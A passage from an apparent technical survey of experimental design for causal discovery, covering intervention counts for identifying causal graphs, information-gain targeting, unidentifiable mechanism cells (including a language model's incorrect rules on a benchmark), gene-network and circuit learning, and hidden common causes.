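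Choosing each target based on earlier results can't reduce the worst case below N − 1 experiments. Suppose that all the variables are adjacent and the researcher starts with the last one in the causal order. No other variable changes, so every other variable must be a cause of it, but the order of those causes is still unknown. If the researcher keeps picking the last of the remaining variables, the search takes N − 1 experiments.

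Condition 2 therefore holds for graphs if there are no hidden common causes and an experimenter can set every variable but one. If the experimenter can set neither of two adjacent variables, the direction of the arrow between them may stay unknown.

### Randomising many variables at once

A researcher who can randomise any number of variables at once, independently of each other, needs far fewer experiments. With eight variables, for example, the researcher numbers them from 0 to 7 in three-digit binary (000 to 111) and runs three experiments, randomising the variables whose first digit is 1 in the first experiment, those whose second digit is 1 in the second, and those whose third digit is 1 in the third.

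| Experiment | Randomise | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| 4 | none | all |

Any two of these numbers differ in at least one digit, and in the experiment for that digit the researcher randomises exactly one of the two variables. Three experiments therefore test the direction between every pair of variables. Variables 2 and 3, for example, are numbered 010 and 011, so the third experiment tests the direction between them.

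The fourth experiment is needed because of variable 7, whose code is 111. The researcher randomises this variable in each of the first three experiments, so none of them can detect another variable's influence on it. If variable 2 does not respond to variable 7, it might cause variable 7 or be unconnected to it. The researcher can find out which by observing the undisturbed system in the fourth experiment. With only seven variables, the researcher can leave out the code 111, and three experiments are enough.

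For N variables, the number of experiments needed is log₂(N) + 1, with the logarithm rounded down. For 1,000 variables, that is ten experiments, compared with 999 if the researcher sets one variable at a time. Eberhardt and colleagues prove that no design can do better in the worst case. Each experiment divides the variables into those the researcher randomises and those they leave alone, and it tests direction only for pairs split between the two groups. If all the variables are adjacent, the larger group contains at least half of them, and every pair within it still needs a test.

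Randomising 500 variables at once is often impossible. If the researcher can randomise at most k variables, and k is less than N/2, the number of experiments becomes

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) log₂(k).

Suppose there are 64 variables and each experiment can randomise at most eight. The researcher divides the variables into eight groups of eight and randomises seven of the groups, one per experiment. This tests the direction of every arrow between groups and every pair for adjacency. With the binary design, three more experiments are enough to find the directions within one group. Each randomises only four variables of the group, so the researcher can work on two groups at a time and cover all eight in 12 experiments. The total is 19, compared with 63 if each experiment randomises a single variable and seven if there is no limit.

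A researcher who has already found the class graph from observational data may need fewer experiments, because the number then depends on the size of the largest *clique*, a set of variables with an undirected line between every two of them. Hauser and Bühlmann (2012), in *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models From Interventional Data*, prove that if the largest clique has ω variables, log₂(ω) further experiments, rounded up, are sufficient and in the worst case necessary. To design these experiments, the researcher colours the variables so that no line joins two of the same colour, which takes only ω colours. The researcher then numbers the colours in binary and uses the same design as before, randomising all the variables of a colour together.

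Suppose 1,000 variables form a chain of undirected lines. Two alternating colours are enough, so a single experiment that randomises every other variable, 500 in all, reveals all 999 directions. Whether that is more practical than several smaller experiments depends on the system. In simulations on 4,000 random models with 10 to 40 variables, Hauser and Bühlmann found that their design needed the fewest experiments, but intervened on slightly more variables in total than a method that picked one variable at a time, at random, from those with an undirected line.

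### How many experiments one particular graph needs

Most graphs require fewer interventions than the worst case. *Verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (Choo, Shiragur and Bhattacharyya, 2022) gives the exact minimum number of single-variable interventions needed to check a graph that an expert has picked from the class.

The reversible arrows, which join two variables with the same parents apart from each other, are also called *covered*. Only an experiment that sets exactly one of the two variables can rule out the graph with that arrow reversed. Choo and colleagues prove that testing every covered arrow is enough, because Meek's rules then determine the directions of all the others. The minimum number of interventions is therefore the size of a *minimum vertex cover*, the smallest set of variables that contains at least one end of every covered arrow. They call this number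 the graph's *verification number*.

| Graph | Covered arrows | Verification number |
|---|---|---|
| Chain or tree without colliders | Those leaving the variable that has no parents | 1 |
| N variables, all adjacent | From each variable to the next in the causal order | N/2, rounded down |
| 20 separate pairs | All 20 | 20 |

If ten variables are all adjacent, five interventions can confirm the right graph, but a researcher who doesn't know the causal order may need nine to find it. The fewest interventions that can confirm a graph is called its verification number. For three variables that are all adjacent, that number is one, and the variable to set is the middle one in the causal order.

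Graphs in the same class can have different verification numbers, so observational data may not show how many interventions are needed. Choo and colleagues give an example with eight variables, in which three triangles share a corner and the eighth variable is attached to that corner. One graph in the class takes three interventions to confirm, and another takes four.

The smallest set of interventions may also not be the cheapest. It is easier to change what people eat than to make them smoke. Suppose that smoking causes many other things, none of which affect each other, and that observational data do not determine the direction of any arrow. One experiment that sets smoking would determine all the directions. If that is impossible or very expensive, the researcher can set each of the other variables instead.

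### Fixed plans and adaptive ones

The verification number is a lower limit on the number of interventions needed to find the graph, because finding the graph also confirms it. How close a researcher can get to this limit depends on whether they see the result of each experiment before choosing the next.

A chain of 15 variables without colliders has 15 possible graphs, because any one of the variables could be the root, the only variable without parents, and all the arrows run outwards from it. Hauser and Bühlmann explain that it makes sense to start in the middle. If the researcher sets the eighth variable and both of its neighbours respond, it is the root. If only the ninth responds, the root is somewhere to the left, and the first of Meek's rules orients everything to the right, so seven graphs remain. A second experiment, on the middle variable of the remaining seven, leaves at most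 three graphs, and a third leaves one.

A researcher who has to fix the plan in advance needs more interventions. Any undirected line could be a covered arrow in the true graph, so the plan has to include at least one end of every line. For a chain of 15 variables, that means intervening on seven of them, one at a time. For a chain of 1,000 variables, the fixed plan takes 500 single-variable interventions and the adaptive plan takes at most nine. Someone who already knew the starting point could confirm it with one.

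Choo and colleagues extend this halving strategy to any class graph. Their program finds a clique whose removal splits each undirected part of the graph into pieces of at most half its size. It sets each variable in the clique, applies Meek's rules, and repeats the process on whatever remains undirected. The number of rounds grows as log₂(N), and each round uses at most twice as many interventions as the verification number. No method can avoid the logarithm in general, because in the chain, finding the starting point among N variables takes about log₂(N) steps, even though one intervention could confirm it.

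This guarantee doesn't hold when a researcher cares only about certain arrows, such as those around one gene. Choo and Shiragur construct graphs for which a single intervention could confirm all the arrows of interest, but that intervention is hard to find. Any search may have to intervene on at least one end of each of these arrows before it finds their directions.

Choosing targets at random also helps against the worst case, because a random order is unlikely to be one that requires N − 1 experiments. Choo and colleagues cite an earlier result by Eberhardt that a random plan needs at most (2N − 1)/3 single-variable interventions on average. For ten variables, that is at most 6.3 on average, compared with nine in the worst case. If the researcher can randomise any number of variables at once, the average grows no faster than the logarithm of the logarithm of N.

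### Random graphs

Katz, Shanmugam and colleagues (2019), in *Size of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes in Random DAG Models*, studied graphs made by randomly ordering the variables and drawing an arrow between each pair with a fixed probability, the density. They prove that the average number of interventions required approaches a constant as the number of variables grows. At a density of 0.5, they estimate with 99% confidence that observation leaves at most 3.5 undirected lines on average, however large the graph. One intervention is enough to orient any given line, so the same bound applies to the average number of interventions required.

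They also simulated graphs with up to 110 variables, always choosing the target that oriented the most arrows. One intervention identified about 50% of the graphs at a density of 0.5 and about 60% at 0.7, and two identified nearly all. At a density of 0.1, one or two interventions made little difference in graphs of more than 30 variables. In sparser graphs the undirected lines often form several unconnected groups, and an experiment on one group gives no information about the others.

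The constant average depends on keeping the density fixed. At a density of 0.1, each variable has about 11 neighbours in a graph of 110 variables and about 110 in a graph of 1,100. In the sparse graphs that Jahn and colleagues studied, the average number of neighbours can stay the same as the graph grows. The number of separate reversible pairs then grows almost in proportion to the number of variables, and even someone who knew the true graph would have to set one variable in each pair to confirm it. If real causal graphs are sparse, the number of single-variable interventions needed will therefore keep growing with the size of the system, although an experiment that randomises one variable from every pair could still orient the arrows in all the pairs at once.

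Researchers may have little control over which variables they can set. For targets chosen at random, *Deriving Causal Order from Single-Variable Interventions* (2024) gives an upper limit on the average number of arrows that run against the estimated causal order. The limit assumes the least favourable case, in which setting a variable visibly changes only its direct effects. Suppose there are 1,000 variables and a coin toss decides whether the researcher sets each one. If half of all pairs are adjacent, the limit is about 500 wrong arrows out of 250,000, or 0.2%. If each variable has only about four neighbours, the limit is about 280 out of 2,000, or 14%.

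*Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) proves that the share of wrong arrows shrinks towards zero as dense graphs grow. For sparse graphs, it proves only that the share stays below a constant. In both cases, the share in a large graph is likely to be close to its average. These results apply to the causal order that best fits the data, and no known program is guaranteed to find that order quickly in a large graph.

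### Choosing the next experiment

A researcher may not be able to run enough experiments to identify the whole graph. *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (2025) distinguishes designs that guarantee a complete answer at the lowest cost from designs that reveal as much as possible on a fixed budget. With a fixed budget, a common approach is to choose the experiment with the largest *expected information gain*.

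The researcher first gives each surviving graph a probability. If G is a graph, a is an experiment and y is its outcome, the expected information gain of a is

EIG(a) = E[log₂ p(y | G, a) − log₂ p(y | a)].

Here p(y | G, a) is the probability of the outcome if G is true, and p(y | a) is its average probability over all the graphs. E is the average over graphs and outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The gain is how much the researcher can expect the experiment to reduce their uncertainty, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If the probability of each outcome is the same under every surviving graph, the two terms are equal and the gain is zero.

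Suppose the three sleep graphs are equally likely and the experiment is large enough to measure the averages accurately. The initial uncertainty is log₂(3), or 1.58 bits. Setting mood removes all of it. Setting sleep identifies X → Y → Z with probability 1/3 and otherwise leaves two equally likely graphs, which is one bit of uncertainty. On average, 2/3 of a bit remains, so the expected gain is 1.58 − 2/3, or 0.92 bits.

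The probabilities of the graphs can change which experiment is worth doing. If the researcher is already 90% sure of X → Y → Z and gives the other two graphs 5% each, setting mood yields 0.57 bits and setting sleep yields 0.47. The sleep experiment now provides 82% of the available information, up from 58%, and may well be the better choice if sleep is easier to control than mood.

*Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) traces the principle to Lindley in 1956, and its application to causal graphs to Tong and Koller and, separately, Murphy in 2001. Researchers can use the same formula to choose questions for a human expert, such as whether one variable causes another. The expert's answer, which may be wrong, then takes the place of an experiment's outcome.

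An exact calculation is rarely possible, because there are about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs on ten variables. *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2025) also uses the formula to choose questions for experts, and estimates the gain by sampling. The program draws graphs according to their current probabilities and simulates an answer from each. It then compares the probability of that answer under the graph that produced it with its average probability under other sampled graphs.

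Some methods use simpler measures. *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025), which covers systems with loops, treats all the surviving graphs as equally likely and chooses targets by the expected size of the surviving set. Hauser and Bühlmann instead choose the variable that leaves the fewest undirected lines in the worst case, so their method doesn't need probabilities. However, looking only one step ahead can lead to more interventions than necessary. They give an example in which two well-chosen interventions would always be enough, but their method takes three because the best choice for the first step makes the later steps harder.

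In their simulations, choosing any variable at random did clearly worse than every other method. Most of the improvement came from choosing at random but skipping variables whose arrows all had known directions, because setting such a variable can't remove any of the surviving graphs. Choosing the best variable at each step helped further, but always picking the variable with the most neighbours did about as well and took much less computation. These results all used perfect data. When the program had to estimate the graph from 50 measurements per experiment, random targets did as well as carefully chosen ones, and choosing carefully clearly helped only with much larger samples, such as 5,000 measurements.

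## When the causes are known but the mechanism is not

Even a complete causal graph doesn't show how a variable responds when its parents take particular values. Two models with the same graph can therefore predict opposite results for the same experiment.

Suppose two pumps, A and B, cool a machine, and a warning lamp depends on both. Pump A occasionally stops by itself. Pump B runs when the machine is working hard, and a controller also starts it whenever A stops. An engineer has the wiring diagram and a year of records. The records show that the lamp is off when both pumps run and on when only one does. They never show both pumps off, because the controller prevents this. Two rules fit these records. The lamp may come on whenever at least one pump is off, or only when exactly one is off. If the second rule is true, the lamp will stay off when both pumps are off and the machine has no cooling.

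### Counting the rules that fit

A *cell* is one combination of values of a variable's parents, or one row of its mechanism's truth table. The lamp has four cells, one for each on/off combination of the pumps. *Cell coverage* is the share of cells that appear in the evidence, here 75%.

A mechanism assigns a value to every cell, meaning every combination of the parents' values. A variable with k binary parents has 2ᵏ cells. Each cell can hold a 0 or a 1, so there are 2^(2ᵏ) possible mechanisms.

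| Parents | Cells | Possible mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

These counts include rules that ignore some of the parents. If every parent is known to matter, the 16 possible rules for two parents drop to ten, but there are still 64,594 for four parents. The number of cells also grows when parents can take more than two values. A gene with four parents that can each be disabled, normal or overexpressed has 3⁴, or 81, cells.

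Without noise, each newly visited cell halves the number of surviving rules. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues prove in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* that when we know the parents and m cells across all the variables are unvisited, exactly 2ᵐ models remain.

Target coverage, meaning which variables and sets of variables someone has intervened on, can be high while some cells are still empty. If the engineer switches A off, the controller starts B and the lamp comes on, as it did in the records. If the engineer switches B off while A is running, the lamp comes on again. The engineer has now intervened on both of the lamp's parents, but the fourth cell, with both pumps off, is still empty. To fill it, the engineer has to switch off both pumps at once, or keep B off until A happens to stop.

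In the search for a graph, finding one arrow could settle the direction of others, but the value in one cell is compatible with any values in the rest. If each experiment visits one cell, filling m empty cells therefore takes m experiments, in any order. Using fewer requires an assumption about the mechanism, such as that turning a parent on can never turn the variable off. With four parents, only 168 of the 65,536 rules satisfy this assumption. Under it, if the variable is on when just one parent is on, it must also be on in the seven other cells where that parent is on. The warning lamp violates the assumption under either rule, so an engineer who made it would exclude the true rule.

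### A wrong rule that fits all the training data

Batzoglou's ReplaySCM test includes a good example. The language model GPT-5.4 saw the results of some interventions on a system of binary variables and had to write a rule for each variable that depends on others. For one of them, X5, it found the right four parents and the wrong rule:

- True rule: X5 = (X3 and X6) iff (X4 or X7).
- Submitted rule: X5 = (X3 and (X4 or (X6 iff X7))) or (X6 and not (X3 or X4 or X7)).

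Here "iff" gives 1 when both sides have the same value. Each entry below shows X5 under the true rule, then under the submitted one.

| | X4 = 0, X7 = 0 | X4 = 0, X7 = 1 | X4 = 1, X7 = 0 | X4 = 1, X7 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X3 = 0, X6 = 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| X3 = 0, X6 = 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| X3 = 1, X6 = 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| X3 = 1, X6 = 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

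The rules differ in three of the sixteen cells: the top left one and two in the third row. The submitted answer reproduced all the training data, which contain no noise, so none of those three cells can have occurred in the data while X5 was following its own mechanism. Coverage for X5 was therefore at most 13 of the 16 cells (81%), and at least eight rules fitted the data. GPT-5.4 could not tell from the data which one was true.

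An experiment that the model had not seen, which set X2, X3 and X6, revealed the error. In one case X3 and X6 were 0, and X4 and X7 were also 0 without being set. The submitted rule predicted that X5 would be 0, but it was 1. Across all the new experiments, the model's answer correctly predicted 97% of the individual values. In a real laboratory, the other 3% would be easy to mistake for measurement error.

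Across the test, the original training data covered 89.5% of cells on average. Five variables with four parents each have 80 cells in total, so even at that rate about eight would be empty, and 2⁸, or 256, models would fit.

### Cells that observation never reaches

Some empty cells will fill with more observations. Suppose a variable has ten parents, each an independent fair coin toss. It takes about 7,700 observations on average to see all 1,024 cells. If each parent is on only one time in ten, the cell with all ten on would still fill in principle, but it turns up on average once in ten billion observations.

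More observations are not enough for the lamp, because the controller prevents the fourth cell from ever occurring. Khanzadeh and colleagues distinguish cells that are empty because they are rare from cells that are empty because they never occur. As observations accumulate, the number of empty cells falls until only those with zero probability are left. Testing a model on new observations can expose a mistake about a rare cell, but not about a cell that never occurs.

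The lamp is not a counterexample to the proof in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, even though its two rules share a graph and observed probabilities but give different results under an intervention. Observed probabilities can determine a mechanism only for combinations of parents' values that have a nonzero probability, and the probability that both pumps are idle is zero.

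Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove that some error about interventions must remain, a result they call the *observational floor*. Fix a set of interventions, and let R(P, P′) be the share of them for which models P and P′ predict different outcomes. Consider any method that looks at observational data and picks a model P̂. The theorem is that

max E[R(P̂, P*)] ≥ ½ max R(P, P′).

On the left, P* is the true model, E is the average over any randomness in the method, and the maximum is over all surviving models that might be true. On the right, the maximum is over all pairs of surviving models.

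The proof uses the two surviving models that disagree most. Both fit the data, so the method receives the same data whichever is true and picks its answer in the same way. The share of disagreements behaves like a distance, so the distances from the answer to the two models add up to at least the distance between them. The method's expected error is therefore at least half the distance between the models in one of the two cases.

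The lamp's two rules disagree about one of the four interventions that set both pumps, so R is 1/4 and the floor is 1/8. An engineer who always assumes that the lamp comes on in that case has an error of zero if that is right and 1/4 if it is wrong. An engineer who chooses between the rules by tossing a coin has an expected error of 1/8, equal to the floor, whichever rule is correct.

The right-hand side depends on which cells occur in the data, not on how often they occur. If two survivors differ in a cell that never occurs, and one of the chosen interventions would show the difference, the floor stays above zero however much data is collected. This is a worst-case result, so the engineer may still guess correctly. Many people would guess that a warning lamp warns of a total failure, but another year of records would not help confirm that guess.

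Khanzadeh and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers. They trained networks on up to 60,000 pictures in which the colour of each handwritten digit always indicated whether it was 5 or more. The networks made no errors on new pictures of this kind, but when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers did not match the digits' shapes 26% of the time. The researchers then gave one digit in ten a random colour, so that the missing combinations of colour and digit occurred. With enough of those pictures, the error fell to 3%.

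### Choosing the simplest rule

When several rules fit equally well, the usual tie-breaker is to choose the simplest. Two more of GPT-5.4's answers in Batzoglou's test show that this can fail, since both fitted all the training data but were wrong.

In the first case, the true rule was that X2 copies X7 if X4 is 1 and copies X1 otherwise. The model's answer was "X6 or X7". This is much shorter but leaves out two of X2's three parents, X1 and X4, and adds X6, which isn't a parent. When X1, X4 and X6 were 1 and X7 was 0, X2 was 0 but the model's rule predicted 1. If we count every variable and operator as one symbol, the model's rules for the whole system had 18 symbols and the true rules had 28.

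The second answer was far too long, with 95 symbols against 23. The true rule for X1 was that exactly one of X2 and X5 is 1, and the model's was "(X5 and not X2) or X6". For the model's rule to fit the training data, X6 must have been 0 whenever X2 and X5 were equal, and 1 whenever X2 was 1 and X5 was 0. The data could therefore have included all four combinations of X2 and X5 without exposing the mistake. Covering every combination of the true parents' values guarantees the right rule only if we already know which variables are the parents. Otherwise, the data must cover the eight combinations of X2, X5 and X6, and at least three of those were missing. The model's full set of rules got every value right in only 37.5% of the new experiments.

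A preference for short rules would have helped in this second case and with X5, where the true rule has seven symbols and the submitted one has 15. In the first case, it would have favoured the mistake. Batzoglou chose these cases as illustrations, so counting them proves little. A search program that Batzoglou ran for comparison gives better evidence. It tried shorter formulas first, and when it knew the order of the variables, it fitted all the training data in 98% of 250 problems. Of those answers, 61% also predicted every new experiment correctly, so short rules that fit the data are often right here, but not always.

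A rule's simplicity also depends on the language it is written in. Batzoglou's test has an operator, xor, for "exactly one of these is 1". With it, "exactly one pump is running" takes three symbols (xor, A, B) and "not both pumps are running" takes four (not, and, A, B). An engineer who picks the shorter rule will expect the lamp to stay dark when both pumps fail. In a language that has only "and", "or" and "not", "exactly one" takes eight symbols, so the same engineer will pick "not both" and expect the lamp to light. The observational floor still applies to someone who always picks the shortest rule, so simplicity can suggest which rule to test first but cannot replace the test.

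### Experiments on gene networks

Biologists look for the rules of gene regulation by disabling or overexpressing genes and measuring the others. Danks, Glymour and Spirtes, in *The Computational and Experimental Complexity of Gene Perturbations for Regulatory Network Search*, give an example with four genes. Gene B is active when A is, and D is active only when A, B and C are all in the same state. Normally all four are active. Disabling A, B and C in turn gives these results:

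| Disabled gene | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An algorithm by Ideker, Thorsson and Karp looks for the smallest set of genes that can account for the changes in D, and finds B and C. The data cover three of the four combinations of their states. The case where both are inactive is missing, so two rules fit the data: D is active only when B and C are both active, or D is active whenever they are in the same state.

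The algorithm fills the empty cell at random when it predicts an experiment's result. It chooses the next experiment by looking for one where candidate networks make different predictions, but only one network is left, and it makes one prediction for each experiment. All experiments therefore look equally useful, and Danks and colleagues conclude that the method gives no guidance in such cases. The rival explanation remains because the cell's true value is still unknown.

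Both rules are wrong because A is also a parent of D. If biologists disable A and C, B also shuts down and D is active, which rules out "both active". If they disable B and C, A stays active and D is inactive, which rules out "same state". Either experiment alone would have left one wrong rule, which would have looked like the answer. Condition 1 had failed when the algorithm chose the smallest set of parents.

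A gene might matter only when the other genes are in one particular combination of states. To be sure that X does not regulate Y, biologists would have to vary X under every combination of states of the remaining genes. If each gene can be left alone, disabled or overexpressed, n genes allow 3ⁿ different experiments, and in the worst case the number needed grows exponentially. Danks and colleagues put the number at 472,392 for nine genes, but they count an experiment again for each pair of genes it tests. There are only 3⁹, or 19,683, different experiments, which is still far more than any laboratory will run.

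Danks and colleagues also analysed real data on nine yeast genes from ten experiments: one on normal yeast and one with each gene disabled. There are about 4.7 × 10²¹ possible graphs on nine genes if loops are allowed, and at least about 10¹⁸ were still consistent with the results. They take this to mean that such experiments can confirm a network proposed on other grounds, but are not a feasible way to find one.

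This seems to conflict with the proof by Eberhardt and colleagues that N − 1 single-variable experiments can identify any loop-free graph on N variables, but they assume that each experiment yields enough data to reveal every dependence, which requires the other variables to vary. When a biologist disables one gene and the rest settle into a fixed state, the experiment shows each mechanism's output for only one combination of inputs.

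Some cells of the experimental design may be impossible to fill. Biologists can disable or overexpress a gene, but they can't hold it at its normal level while they change others. Suppose that X regulates Z only when Y is at its normal level, and that any change to X also moves Y away from that level. Condition 2 fails in this case, and Danks and colleagues point out that experiments of this kind may never reveal the effect of X on Z.

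### When each gene has few parents

*Identification of genetic networks from a small number of gene expression patterns* (1999) proves that a small number of examples is enough to identify the network if each gene has only a few parents. Each example gives the state of the whole network and the state that follows it.

To see roughly why, suppose that each of 1,000 genes has at most two parents. Each gene then has about 8 million possible combinations of two parents and a rule. A wrong candidate and the true rule involve at most four genes between them and disagree on at least one of the 16 combinations of those genes' values, so they disagree in a random state of the network with probability at least 1/16. After T random examples, the expected number of wrong candidates left, over all the genes, is at most 8 × 10⁹ × (15/16)ᵀ. This bound falls below 0.01 after 425 examples, or after 746 if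 there are a million genes.

These examples have to start from random states. An undisturbed deterministic network eventually repeats the same cycle of states, so observing it may never provide such examples. Biologists are also far from being able to set every gene at random in a living cell.

Akutsu and colleagues studied more realistic experiments, in which researchers disable or overexpress chosen genes and measure all the others. The number of experiments needed can again grow exponentially if a gene can have any number of parents. Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues (2008) note in *Learning large-alphabet and analog circuits with value injection queries* that the problem becomes tractable when each gene has few parents or follows a sufficiently restricted kind of rule.

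A tractable search can still be slow if researchers can change only a few genes at a time. Suppose that 1,000 genes are normally inactive, and that another gene becomes active only when two particular genes among the 1,000 are both active. An experiment that overexpresses four genes tests six of the 499,500 possible pairs, so finding the right pair may take more than 83,000 experiments. If researchers could overexpress any number of genes at once, they would need only about 20 experiments. They could list the genes and overexpress the first 500, then more or fewer depending on the response, and find whichever gene of the pair comes later in the list in ten steps. They could then keep that gene active and find the other in ten more. But a cell is unlikely to survive changes to 500 genes.

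### Experiments on circuits

Electronic circuits raise the same problem, since a gate is a mechanism and the wires that feed it are its parents. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) describes a test in which a language model chooses the inputs of a hidden circuit and sees the output of every gate. With four inputs and eight gates, each an AND, OR or NOT, the paper's formula gives up to about 4 × 10¹³ possible circuits, although the paper states 10¹². Each query returns one of 2⁸, or 256, possible sets of gate outputs. Telling that many circuits apart would take at least six queries, or five by the paper's figure, and 16 queries are enough to try every possible input.

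Running all 16 queries may still leave some input combinations untested at gates inside the circuit. Suppose one wire carries "a and b", another carries "a or b", and both feed the same gate. The first wire can't be on while the second is off. To see how the gate would respond to that combination, someone has to set the internal wires directly.

*Learning a circuit by injecting values* (2006) introduced a model of such experiments. The experimenter can set any wires, including internal ones, but sees only the circuit's final output. This gives more control than the gene experiments but much less measurement. The aim is to find a circuit that gives the same output as the true one in every experiment, so a wire that can't affect the output doesn't matter.

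To test a gate deep inside the circuit, the experimenter needs a path that carries its effect to the output. If the path passes through an AND gate, the gate's other input has to be 1, since otherwise the gate's output is 0 whatever happens earlier. Finding such settings is feasible for some kinds of circuit and not for others:

| Circuit | Learning by setting wires |
|---|---|
| Any gates, few inputs per gate, depth growing as the logarithm of the circuit's size | Polynomial time |
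| AND, OR and NOT gates, any number of inputs, fixed depth | Polynomial time |
| AND and OR gates, any number of inputs, any depth | Exponentially many experiments |
| AND and OR gates, two inputs each, any depth | NP-hard |

Depth is the length of the longest path to the output, and "NP-hard" means a fast method is very unlikely to exist. The first result partly extends to circuits with random gates. Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues (2009) adapted its method of test paths to these circuits in *Learning Acyclic Probabilistic Circuits Using Test Paths*.

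Angluin and colleagues give an example of a circuit that is hard to learn when its wires can carry many possible values. Each of several wires carries a person's name, and a chain of gates passes a signal to the output only if all these people know one another. Learning this circuit exactly requires finding such a group, if there is one. No known method finds large groups of this kind quickly, even with a complete list of who knows whom. They show that the difficulty disappears if each gate has few inputs and no wire feeds a gate both directly and by a longer route. They extend this result to continuous values by assuming that a small change in a gate's inputs changes its output only slightly, so that testing a grid of values is enough to learn the circuit approximately.

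Counterexamples also change the results. Suppose the learner can propose a circuit and be told either that it is right or that it fails in a particular experiment. *Learning a circuit by injecting values* proves that polynomial time is then enough to learn circuits of any depth, provided each gate has few inputs or all gates are AND, OR or NOT. This includes the AND and OR circuits that otherwise require exponentially many experiments. A short series of experiments can therefore identify such a circuit, and the difficulty is in choosing which experiments to run.

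When the list of candidates is explicit enough, a computer can look for those experiments. *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis* (2026) compares random queries with chosen ones on circuits whose behaviour depends on a hidden key. A solver chooses each query so that the keys not yet ruled out would give different results. For one circuit, eleven chosen queries determined the key exactly, while eleven random ones left 13.22 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to about 9,500 equally likely keys. For another, 100 random queries eliminated none of the 2³² possible keys.

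Random queries sometimes leave less uncertainty than chosen ones because they take so little time to generate that many more can be used. For a third circuit, 100 random queries left one bit of uncertainty, while twelve chosen queries left 5.46 bits. The time needed to choose queries varies enormously. The solver took three seconds to find ten queries for one circuit and six minutes to find twelve for another. For one more circuit, finding the first query took 35 minutes, which left no time to find a second.

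## Hidden common causes and the limits of experiment

The counts of experiments needed to find a graph were based on the assumption that no unmeasured variable influences two measured ones. That assumption is rarely safe, which is one reason to run randomised experiments. If a coin toss decides who sleeps well, nothing else in people's lives, measured or not, can affect their sleep. The experiment then shows whether sleep affects work. It may not show whether the effect is direct or runs through another measured variable, and randomising each of the other variables in turn may not show this either.

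### Does sleep affect work directly?

Suppose that sleep (X) improves mood (Y) and mood improves work (Z), giving the chain X → Y → Z. Suppose also that the survey leaves out two common causes. A quiet home helps people both sleep and work, and a good manager improves both their mood and their work. *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* (Eberhardt, 2013) compares two graphs of this form, one with an added arrow X → Z, meaning that sleep also affects work directly, and one without it. Both graphs imply the same independences in passive observation and in every experiment that sets a single variable.

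In the survey, sleep and work are associated in both graphs. Comparing people in the same mood doesn't remove the association, because people with quiet homes still tend to sleep better and get more done.

Randomizing sleep removes the arrow from home to sleep. Sleep still affects work through mood, so the two stay associated whether or not there is a direct arrow from sleep to work. Comparing people in the same mood blocks that path, but it also links sleep to the manager, because mood is a collider with arrows from both. The manager also affects work, so sleep and work stay associated even without a direct arrow.

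Setting mood cuts the arrows into mood, so sleep can no longer affect work through it. But the quiet home still links sleep to work in both graphs. Setting work does not help, because it removes every arrow into work, including the one in question.

If the researcher sets sleep and mood together, the home no longer affects sleep, and neither sleep nor the manager affects mood. This leaves the direct arrow as the only possible connection between sleep and work. Assuming faithfulness, the two will be associated if the arrow exists and independent if it doesn't.

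### Setting all variables but one

Eberhardt shows that for any number N of measured variables, some pair of graphs implies the same independences in every experiment that sets at most N − 2 variables. Telling those graphs apart requires setting N − 1 variables at the same time. With three measured variables, for example, the experiment must set two at once.

One such experiment may not be enough. In Eberhardt's proof, a hidden cause influences every pair of variables, and the researcher already knows the causal order except for that of the first two. To test whether the first variable directly affects the fourth, the researcher has to set the first three and leave the fourth free. Holding the second and third fixed statistically isn't enough, for the same reason that comparing people in the same mood wasn't. To test for a direct effect on the fifth variable, the researcher has to set the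 first four, and so on. Each test sets a variable that the previous test had to leave free, so each test needs its own experiment. Finding the order of the first two variables may take two more experiments, which brings the total to N. Ten variables would then require ten experiments, compared with four when there are no hidden common causes, and the largest of the ten would set nine variables.

When Eberhardt and colleagues proved their bounds for systems without hidden common causes, they also conjectured that for systems that have hidden common causes, N single-variable experiments would always be enough, as would 2 log₂(N) experiments on many variables at once. The sleep example refutes the first conjecture, and the requirement of N experiments refutes the second for large systems.

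The second figure is correct for the easier question of which variables affect which, directly or indirectly. Addanki, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents*, explain that 2 log₂(N) experiments are enough to answer it. For every pair, one experiment has to set the first variable and leave the second free, and another has to do the reverse. Observational data can't replace either experiment, because an association in the data might come from a hidden cause. The earlier binary design meets this requirement if the researcher runs two experiments per digit, one setting the variables with a 1 in that place and one setting those with a 0. For 1,000 variables, that takes 20 experiments.

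Researchers don't always have to set all variables but one to find the direct arrows. Addanki and colleagues prove that it is enough to set the supposed cause and the variables they call *p-colliders*, while holding the effect's other direct and indirect causes fixed statistically. A p-collider is a collider on a path between the two variables that also directly or indirectly causes one of them. Mood is the only p-collider between sleep and work.

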